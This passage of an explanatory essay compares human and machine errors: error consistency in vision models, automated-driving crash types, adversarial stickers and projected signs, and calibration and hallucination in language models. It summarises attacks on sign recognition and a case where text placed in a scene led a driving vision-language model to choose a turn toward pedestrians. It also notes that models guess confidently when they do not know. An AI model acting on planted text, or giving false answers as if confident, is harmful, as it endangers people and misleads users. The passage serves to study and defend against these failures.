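The evidence from exam questions is similar. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), earlier studies found that language models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. Models judge absolute difficulty less reliably. Ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test of 1,031 questions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models were not necessarily better at estimating what students would find hard, and that they tended to agree with one another on estimates that differed systematically from the students' results. Estimating difficulty is a different task from answering the questions, so this is only indirect evidence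 about where the models fail.

Schneier and Sanders's claim about signs of ignorance is better supported. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings had little relation to whether they succeeded.

It is therefore too strong to call these errors random. Many of them would surprise a person, but they could still follow a pattern based on something people don't notice. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare machines and people case by case.

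### Measuring error consistency

Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time may fail on the same cases or on entirely different ones, and their accuracy does not distinguish the two. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that does. They called it error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to check whether two people's judgements agree:

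κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be, given each observer's accuracy, if their errors were independent. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. If observed agreement is 0.86, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

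In this example each observer misclassifies ten images, and three of the ten are the same. Chance alone would produce one shared error on average. If all ten were the same, κ would be 1, and if none were, it would be about −0.11. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives another interpretation of κ. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same level of agreement. Here κ is 0.22, so that proportion is 22 per cent.

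κ records only whether an answer was right, which is an important limitation for an error catalogue. If a person mistakes a bird for a fish and a network mistakes the same bird for a chair, κ counts that as agreement, although the difference would matter to a designer.

κ is also hard to interpret when accuracy is very high. If two observers each misclassify one of 100 images, κ is 1 when they miss the same image and about −0.01 when they miss different ones, so a single image can make the difference between perfect consistency and none. If neither makes an error, the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 responses from each observer and to choose images hard enough that accuracy is near 75 per cent and no higher than 90.

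Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If a person is right on 75 images in 100 and a model is right on 95, they must disagree on at least 20. Expected agreement is 0.725 and observed agreement can be at most 0.80, so κ cannot exceed about 0.27. A model can therefore have a low κ partly because it is more accurate than the person.

### People and networks looking at the same pictures

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues reused data from ten people who had each sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The pictures included line drawings, silhouettes, and objects given the surface texture of something else. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures.

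On the pictures with the wrong texture, κ was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks made much the same errors as one another, even when their designs differed. On the line drawings, κ was 0.793 between two networks from different families. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the line drawings or the pictures with the wrong texture.

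Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on images altered in 17 ways, and tested 52 models on the same images. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets. On 12 of the sets, more robust models still did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models did make more human-like errors, especially if they had been trained on very large numbers of images.

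The same study found that networks of the same design trained on very different images shared fewer errors than networks of quite different designs trained on the same images. This suggests that training data affect which errors a network makes more than its design does. If so, developers could use one another's lists of errors to anticipate failures in networks trained on similar images. Adding a second network to check the first would also catch fewer errors than a designer might hope.

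Klein and colleagues later reanalysed the 2021 data, repeatedly drawing random samples from the original responses and recalculating κ to see how much it varied. In simulations with 400 images, the margin of uncertainty in κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap that the 2021 study had found between people and machines. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people. The ranking among models was less certain, because each model's range of plausible values overlapped with that of the model next to it.

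By then the test images had also become dated, because models trained on billions of pictures from the internet had already seen plenty of blurred and noisy ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that such models were unlikely to have seen, such as covering objects with stickers or rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Nineteen people classified 11,400 images in total in the laboratory. On most distortions the best models matched or beat the best person. With stickers, which hid between 66 and 92 per cent of the object, the best model averaged 53 per cent accuracy and the best person 36 per cent, probably because the model used clues in the background.

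Li and colleagues report κ between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. They conclude that the models use different strategies from people. However, each participant saw different images, so the experiment doesn't measure how consistent people are with one another, which makes it hard to judge whether 0.45 is low.

Some of the difference between people and machines comes from the level of detail each uses. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a model. Its κ with people, who had seen the unblurred images, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to human-to-human consistency. They attribute this to human vision picking up mainly coarse detail during a glimpse of a fifth of a second, while the model also uses fine texture. A model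 can be most consistent with people only if its accuracy is roughly the same as theirs, so a model more accurate than people would have to give up some of that accuracy, which an engineer who wanted the safest system would usually prefer to keep.

### Difficulty and accuracy

People may easily recognise an image with a given amount of blur but not one with the same amount of another distortion. Averaging over both can hide where machines and people differ. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore rescaled the 2021 images by human performance. For each kind and degree of distortion, they measured how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on undistorted images, relative to the normal spread between people. They then sorted the conditions into four groups and set aside the hardest, where people were only guessing.

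Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, were the most consistently human-like at both moderate and severe difficulty. Among models trained on images alone, older convolutional networks were closer to people on moderately hard images, and newer vision transformers were closer on severely distorted ones. No model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with one another. On moderately hard images, however, the specific wrong answers that several models gave matched people's nearly as often as people's wrong answers matched one another, so some images seem to mislead people and machines in the same way.

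More recent models complicate the conclusion that none reaches the human level. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but 30 of those were less consistent with people than people were with one another. The other four, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people as another person would be. In 37 per cent of all pairs of models, the more accurate model made the less human-like errors.

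Eighty images is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the result for those four models is tentative. For the other 30, unequal accuracy may explain part of the gap among the most accurate models. Athreya and Malladi argue that the gap is not an artefact of the measure, because κ corrects for chance, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high κ can be. People were right about 75 per cent of the time on silhouettes in the 2020 study, so a model with 95 per cent accuracy could not have a κ above 0.27 with them. The 2021 study found that accuracy and human-like errors rise together on some kinds of image, including silhouettes, so the four models may be less human-like on other kinds.

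It is unclear whether designers should want machines to make human-like errors. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that errs as people do is more predictable, and catalogues of human error would describe its errors better. But a person would also be worse at catching them. If a person and a machine are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, both are wrong on one case in 100. With a κ of 0.22, both are wrong on three in 100, and with a κ of 1, on ten in 100. A driver supervising driver-assistance software is useful partly because the two make different errors, provided that the driver is paying attention.

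### Crash types in driving

These experiments tested single images, usually shown briefly, whereas a driver sees a scene develop and has more time to correct a first impression. κ is also hard to apply to ordinary driving. People and automated systems get through almost every junction without a crash, so their accuracy is far too high for κ to be informative. No two drivers meet exactly the same situation on the road. Researchers could show people and software the same recorded scenes, but they would have to choose scenes that people often misjudge, and the results might not apply to normal traffic.

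Most comparisons in driving therefore use crashes. Analysts can calculate the rate of each crash type, meaning the number per million miles, and the mix, meaning each type's share of the total. The two can change in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, and assume that human drivers and automated cars cover the same distance on the same roads:

| Crash type | Human drivers | Automated cars |
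|---|---|---|
| Runs into the vehicle ahead | 40 | 4 |
| Hits crossing traffic at a junction | 30 | 6 |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 20 | 18 |
| Hits a gate, pole or other fixed object | 10 | 12 |
| All crashes | 100 | 40 |

The automated cars have 60 per cent fewer crashes. They rarely run into the vehicle ahead, since software does not text or fall asleep. They have much less control over whether somebody else runs into them, so crashes of that type hardly decline, and their share of the total rises from 20 to 45 per cent. Collisions with fixed objects increase in number as well as in share. This increase cannot be seen in the total, but it is the only result in the table that points to a new weakness.

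Data that contain only crashes can mislead in the other direction. Researchers can match each automated crash with human crashes in similar light and weather on similar roads, then compare the types of crash. This removes some unfair comparisons, such as comparing city robotaxis with drivers on icy country roads. But in the invented example, the odds that a crash is a collision from behind are more than three times as high for automated cars, even though other vehicles hit them less often per mile. Researchers can find that lower rate only if they know how far each group drove.

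The miles driven also have to be comparable. A company that keeps its cars off flooded or unmapped roads avoids some of the hardest miles, while human totals include them. Human drivers seldom report minor bumps, but robotaxi companies must report theirs, so including minor crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are. Counting only serious crashes avoids much of this problem but requires data from many more miles.

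Crash data for driver assistance reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver, so they cannot be used as a profile of the software's errors alone. The driver can prevent some software errors from becoming crashes by taking over when the situation looks dangerous, but may also fail to take over.

The crashes in NHTSA's closed Waymo investigation are not a representative sample of Waymo crashes either, because the agency was looking into particular kinds of unexpected behaviour, such as collisions with gates and chains. They are good evidence that these errors occur, but not of how large a share of all Waymo crashes they account for.

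A different mix of errors matters even when the total falls, because roads are designed around human error. Rumble strips help drowsy drivers but not software, which doesn't get drowsy. Road authorities have had less reason to make a thin chain across an entrance easy for a camera to detect, but a city with many robotaxis might need to.

Crash types are also too coarse to identify an error form. In the statistics, the Tempe crash is a car hitting a pedestrian who was crossing at night away from a crosswalk, and human drivers have many such crashes. Better street lighting might help a human driver who would otherwise see the pedestrian too late, but it would not have stopped Uber's software from discarding her tracking history.

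## Why can a small change to an image or a road sign mislead a machine?

Nobody intended phantom braking or the robotaxi errors, but people can also make a machine err deliberately. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, often so slightly that a person would barely notice the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures of handwritten digits that people could still read easily. A network that misread fewer than 1 per cent of the original digits misread 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

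### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier is linear. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a score above zero means "stop sign" and a score below zero means "speed limit". Each picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a stop sign scores +0.3.

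Someone could now change every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. They would darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights, so that every change lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004, but 10,000 of them lower it by 0.4. The score falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes "speed limit", although the photograph looks the same.

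The changes have this effect because they all push the score the same way. If each pixel went up or down by 0.004 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.004, a hundred times less. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. In a picture with only 100 pixels, the score would move by just 0.004 even if every change pushed it the same way.

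Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a real linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, in the direction set by that pixel's weight, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. This change was much larger than the one in the invented example, but the digits remained legible.

### Rival explanations

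Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic applies to deep networks, even though these have many layers and no single weight for each pixel. Their reason was that engineers deliberately build the networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. As evidence, they altered images with a quick method that treats the network as linear near each image, and the altered images misled a wide variety of networks.

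*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that a network's output changes in a straight line between an image and its altered copy. The two images lay in different linear regions, so the output did not follow a single straight line from one to the other. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the alteration than in random directions. Small changes can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear, so the result refutes only the strict version of the explanation.

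Another explanation is that networks have seen too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found that a network needs significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy on altered images than on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that, with more data and computing power, reached 73.71 per cent accuracy on altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That was about three points better than the previous record, but the trend pointed to a ceiling that more data would not remove. Chen, Min and colleagues proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that, in simplified statistical models, extra data can widen the gap between networks trained to resist alterations and ordinary networks.

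One explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people don't see but that do help to identify an object, and that a small alteration can reverse these patterns. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, so it uses these fragile patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails.

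"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training picture was altered slightly, until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and was then labelled with that class. To a person, a dog labelled "ship" would look mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained information about what ships and dogs normally look like. In a harder version, all pictures of the same class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would mislabel them in the test, but the new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

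This also explains why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to mislead one model misleads another trained separately. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five different designs of network on the mislabelled pictures. The original adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

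Other researchers have since qualified the theory. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns may be less strange than they sound. They could be small details of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, for example.

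In the most careful check, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent, so the central result holds. They also found a second kind of adversarial example, which exploits an irregularity in one network. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and checked whether an altered image also affected the copies. When pixels could change by up to 3 steps in 255, about 40 per cent of the successful alterations had little effect on the copies. At 8 steps, almost all of them affected the copies.

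Errors peculiar to one network were also easy to undo. Crawford and colleagues altered images to mislead one network but not its copies. After small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes, the network classified about 86 per cent of these images correctly, but it still misclassified 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples. A camera on a moving car sees a sign from a constantly changing angle, so such errors are probably the less dangerous kind on the road.

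A newer explanation is that a network usually has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many slight effects into a large one, as in the linear example. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that more sharing made small artificial networks more vulnerable, and that training them to resist alterations reduced the sharing. They could not vary the sharing directly in a realistic network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that the transfer of attacks between artificial networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. They present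 superposition as sufficient to cause the weakness but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on one mechanism. The theory of fragile patterns has held up best as an explanation of why errors transfer between models, but it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Too little data is at most a contributing cause.

### From digital images to road signs

An attacker can rarely edit the image inside a car's computer, so the alteration has to be on the sign, survive printing, and work from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that met these conditions and looked like graffiti. On a real stop sign, the stickers made a classifier misclassify it as a sign the researchers had chosen, such as a 45 mph speed limit, in 100 per cent of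 laboratory images and 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

The researchers had built that classifier themselves, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the same pictures and videos through two widely used detectors, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. Both detected the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A detector seldom draws its box exactly round the sign, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the pattern's effect. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that they had extended their method to one of the two detectors.

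Researchers then tested equipment already in cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled a commercial system in real driving. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) reports that other researchers confused lane-following systems by putting cheap stickers on the road.

Projected light can mislead a camera as stickers can, and it leaves no evidence behind. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a false sign beside a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, and a driver-assistance camera in a passing car read the limit as 90. The camera also read a projected 88 as 80 and a projected 180 as 110, which suggests that it matched unfamiliar numbers to signs it could recognise. According to a Wired article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, a false image lasting 0.42 seconds misled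 a Tesla system, and one lasting 0.125 seconds misled a system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras.

These projections differ from the altered photographs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that a projected lane line looks authentic to people too, and that it exploits what the model is supposed to do. When a sign is projected, the software correctly recognises a picture of a sign but wrongly treats it as a real one, a mistake that a driver who noticed the drone would probably not make.

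### Why the attacks often fail on real cars

The successful attacks on commercial systems each involved one or two products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They borrowed or rented the cars and reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a camera. They designed the alterations using publicly available research models, because the manufacturers do not publish their software, and then drove each car past the signs.

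Of 30 combinations of attack method, research model, car and sign, 28 had no effect. The other two succeeded in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers when those attacks were transferred between models.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. They showed a sign to each stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work every time the camera might detect it, because the car remembers the sign after a single detection.

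Suppose that a car has 20 separate chances to detect a stop sign as it approaches, and that stickers hide the sign 90 per cent of the time. The chance that they hide it all 20 times is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The real chance would be higher because successive images are similar. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some attacks with success rates of 50 to 90 per cent on earlier measures succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

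Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it was also not misled, and the car that was misled had it. The manufacturers' networks may differ from the research models that Wang and colleagues used to design the stickers. The tests were also run on a sunny rooftop car park at 5 mph, with three runs for each combination, so they don't show how the cars would perform at higher speeds or in poor light.

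The same memory makes false signs more effective. If a false sign has only a 10 per cent chance of misleading the car on each of the 20 attempts in the example, it has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, after which the car stores a sign that was never there. This may partly explain why very brief projections worked in the earlier experiments, although Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

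### Text that acts as an instruction

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which can describe a scene, reason about it in words and choose a manoeuvre. These models can also read, which creates another weakness, because text in the scene can mislead them. In an experiment in *CHAI* (2025), one such system detected pedestrians crossing and chose to brake. When the researchers added misleading text to the scene, the system still identified the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the signals, but it chose to turn left, which would have taken the car towards the pedestrians. Its stated reason was that the turn followed the traffic signals. In the terms that Ezell and colleagues use for AI agents, this was a failure of decision-making rather than observation.

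The text also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so people nearby who read only English might not realise what it was for. This attack works without invisible changes. It resembles the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's assistant, where hidden instructions in an email could make the software act for the sender. Drivers follow written instructions from road authorities, but they wouldn't turn left into pedestrians because of a placard.

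Altered images can affect these systems as well. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car that normally drove straight along its route veered left under attack and hit roadside fences. The researchers also tested small vehicles on a track they had built, where the system completed only 72.22 per cent of its runs even without an attack. That is far less reliable than a commercial product, so these results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it would occur on public roads.

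### Do people have a counterpart?

Visual illusions are the obvious human comparison. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Illusions also transfer, since a drawing that misleads one person misleads most others. Road engineers use this when they paint lines across a road at shrinking intervals, which makes drivers feel they are going faster and encourages them to slow down.

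Changes designed to mislead machines can influence people too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) selected changes that transferred strongly between several models, and adapted the models to match the early stages of human vision. The changes affected how people classified images they saw only briefly. This supports the idea that people and networks share some patterns, but the effect on people is weaker than the effect on machines. Influencing a hurried choice is different from making somebody confidently call a stop sign a speed limit, and a driver can usually look again.

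*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people on the altered pictures that its record-setting network misclassified, and they misclassified many of them too. The alterations had probably changed those pictures so much that the original labels were no longer fair answers. Counting these cases as machine errors makes the network look less reliable, compared with people, than it is.

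It is still much easier to find images that mislead a network than images that mislead people. Psychologists have collected illusions for more than a century, and the known ones fit in a book, but an engineer with access to a network can compute a new adversarial example for almost any picture in seconds.

### What a catalogue can record

An error catalogue can describe in general how a small change, or many small changes that all push the same way, leads the model to a wrong answer that few people would give, but it cannot list every instance. In the hypothetical picture of 10,000 pixels, each pixel's value can go up or down, so the number of possible patterns has more than 3,000 digits, and a slightly different photograph needs its own list.

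The catalogue also cannot give a useful error rate, as human reliability analysis tries to, because an attacker chooses the conditions that cause the error. Random graffiti on a stop sign will rarely change the image in the particular way that misleads a network, but an attacker designs a sticker to do so. A designer would do better to record what an attacker needs, such as a copy of the model or a similar one, access to the sign, and a way to keep the alteration working as the car approaches.

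Transfer makes one developer's findings useful to others, because an image that misleads one network is a sensible test for the next. It is often incomplete and can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples and compared it with an ordinary one. Examples made for the adversarially trained network misled the ordinary one 40.9 per cent of the time, while examples made for the ordinary network misled the adversarially trained one only 19.6 per cent of the time. The test on commercial cars shows that success against research models does not reliably predict success against a particular product. A car that passes another developer's examples may still fail on examples made for its own software.

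Training on adversarial examples protects a network against the general kind of alteration without a list of specific cases, but it makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, it raised accuracy on altered pictures from 0.7 to 61.6 per cent when pixels could change by up to 8 steps in 255. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent, or 63 more errors in every 1,000 pictures. For a car that meets thousands of unaltered signs for every altered one, the added errors could outweigh the protection. Protections outside the network can have smaller drawbacks. For example, a car whose map already marks a junction as a stop may still stop there when stickers hide the sign from its camera.

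## Do machines show any sign of doubt when conditions are unfamiliar?

The network that misread Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits gave its wrong answers with high confidence, so its output gave no warning of the errors. People often give a warning when they are unsure. A driver slows down at a strange junction, and the drivers behind see the brake lights. A nurse asks a colleague to check a dose. Error-tolerant design relies on such hesitation because it gives somebody else a chance to step in before the error does harm.

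A machine can show doubt without feeling anything, by signalling when its output is likely to be wrong. It might report low confidence, slow down or request help. To be useful, the signal has to reach a person or another safeguard in time. In the Tempe crash, the software's repeated reclassifications were a good sign that something was wrong, but its alert came too late for the operator to act.

### How well do people judge their own knowledge?

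Metacognition is people's ability to judge their own knowledge and performance. In a typical experiment, volunteers answer general-knowledge questions and state how sure they are of each answer. They are right more often when they feel surer, but on average they are overconfident, and they are often wrong about things they call certain. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions, while on very easy ones people tend to be slightly underconfident. Prompt feedback makes these judgments more accurate. Weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained, are good at stating accurate probabilities. Drivers get much less feedback, and in surveys most rate themselves as better than average.

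People are also unlikely to hesitate when a new situation resembles one they know, as at Three Mile Island. Human doubt is therefore a useful but unreliable safeguard. It is fairer to compare machines with real operators than with an imagined one who always knows when to ask.

### How a classifier produces a confidence figure

An image classifier gives each possible class a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, and engineers usually treat the largest as the classifier's confidence:

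confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a network scores a picture 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ship. The softmax formula converts these scores to 67 per cent for dog, 24 per cent for cat and 9 per cent for ship. If all three scores were five times as large (10, 5 and 0), the confidence in dog would be 99.3 per cent. The formula depends only on the differences between the scores and does not account for whether the network has ever processed anything like the picture.

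Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network can become almost certain of its answer on inputs far from those it was trained on. Its units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network is linear within each of many regions of possible inputs. If an input is scaled up indefinitely, it eventually stays within one region. From then on, the differences between the class scores grow in proportion to the input, and the confidence in one class approaches 100 per cent. This happens for almost any starting input. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only delays it.

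Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the proof does not apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs and ships, and gave it photographs of house numbers, for which every available answer was wrong. Its average confidence on these was 80 per cent, compared with 95 per cent on ordinary test pictures. On random noise it was 83 per cent.

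### Calibration

A confidence figure is useful if it matches how often the system is right, a match called calibration. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 95 per cent confidence and 70 are right. The gap is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. To summarise a whole test, researchers group the answers by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error. If the same system also gave 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and 60 were right, the gap in that group would be zero and the expected calibration error would be 0.125.

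A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful warning. The system in this example got 130 of 200 answers right. If it had stated 65 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used that figure to tell right answers from wrong ones. A designer also needs confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

Engineers can correct a network's calibration well on familiar data by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on pictures it did not train on, then adjusting the confidence to match. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work when the data differ from the training data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard sets of pictures, and also tested networks that classified text and predicted clicks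 on advertisements.

With every method tested, accuracy and the quality of the confidence figures worsened as the test data shifted further from the training data. The standard correction worked on familiar pictures and slight distortions, but the calibration error rose significantly as the distortions became stronger. On the advertising data, the corrected network was worse under shift than the uncorrected one. Good calibration on ordinary test data therefore shows little about how a system will behave in fog or on an unmapped road.

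These networks were small by current standards. Newer vision models have trained on billions of pictures, so fewer scenes are unfamiliar to them and their confidence may be misplaced less often, though these failures would be no easier to notice.

### Why language models guess

Language models, unlike picture classifiers, can put doubt into words, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking what the user means. They often give a specific but false answer instead, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

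In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that the model can learn, and others, such as birthdays, do not. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. A model that has never processed a person's birthday cannot sort the one true date from 364 false ones, so it will make errors when it generates one. In a simplified setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be wrong on at least 20 per cent of birthday questions after this stage.

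Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers judge their models by tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. A guess might earn a point on those tests, while "I don't know" never does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They compare the models to students taking exams, but add that students learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside exams.

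One proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for braking.

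The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The experiment supports the claim that grading affects guessing, but it does not show that new tests would stop models from guessing. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing part of the problem to public benchmarks.

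### Do the newest models admit ignorance?

Whether machines show doubt depends heavily on the model and the question. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The net score in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026 the highest score was 54, even though the company had lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

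The leading models reached their scores in different ways. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, the published figures give roughly these results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly answered (%) | Net score | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
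| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in the test. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini would be a much better operator for a task where a wrong answer has serious consequences, despite its lower accuracy.

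Other tests, mostly of smaller or older models, give less encouraging results. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five models with publicly available weights 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject left out. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer for only 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. Of the answers they attempted, 52 per cent were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the complete questions.

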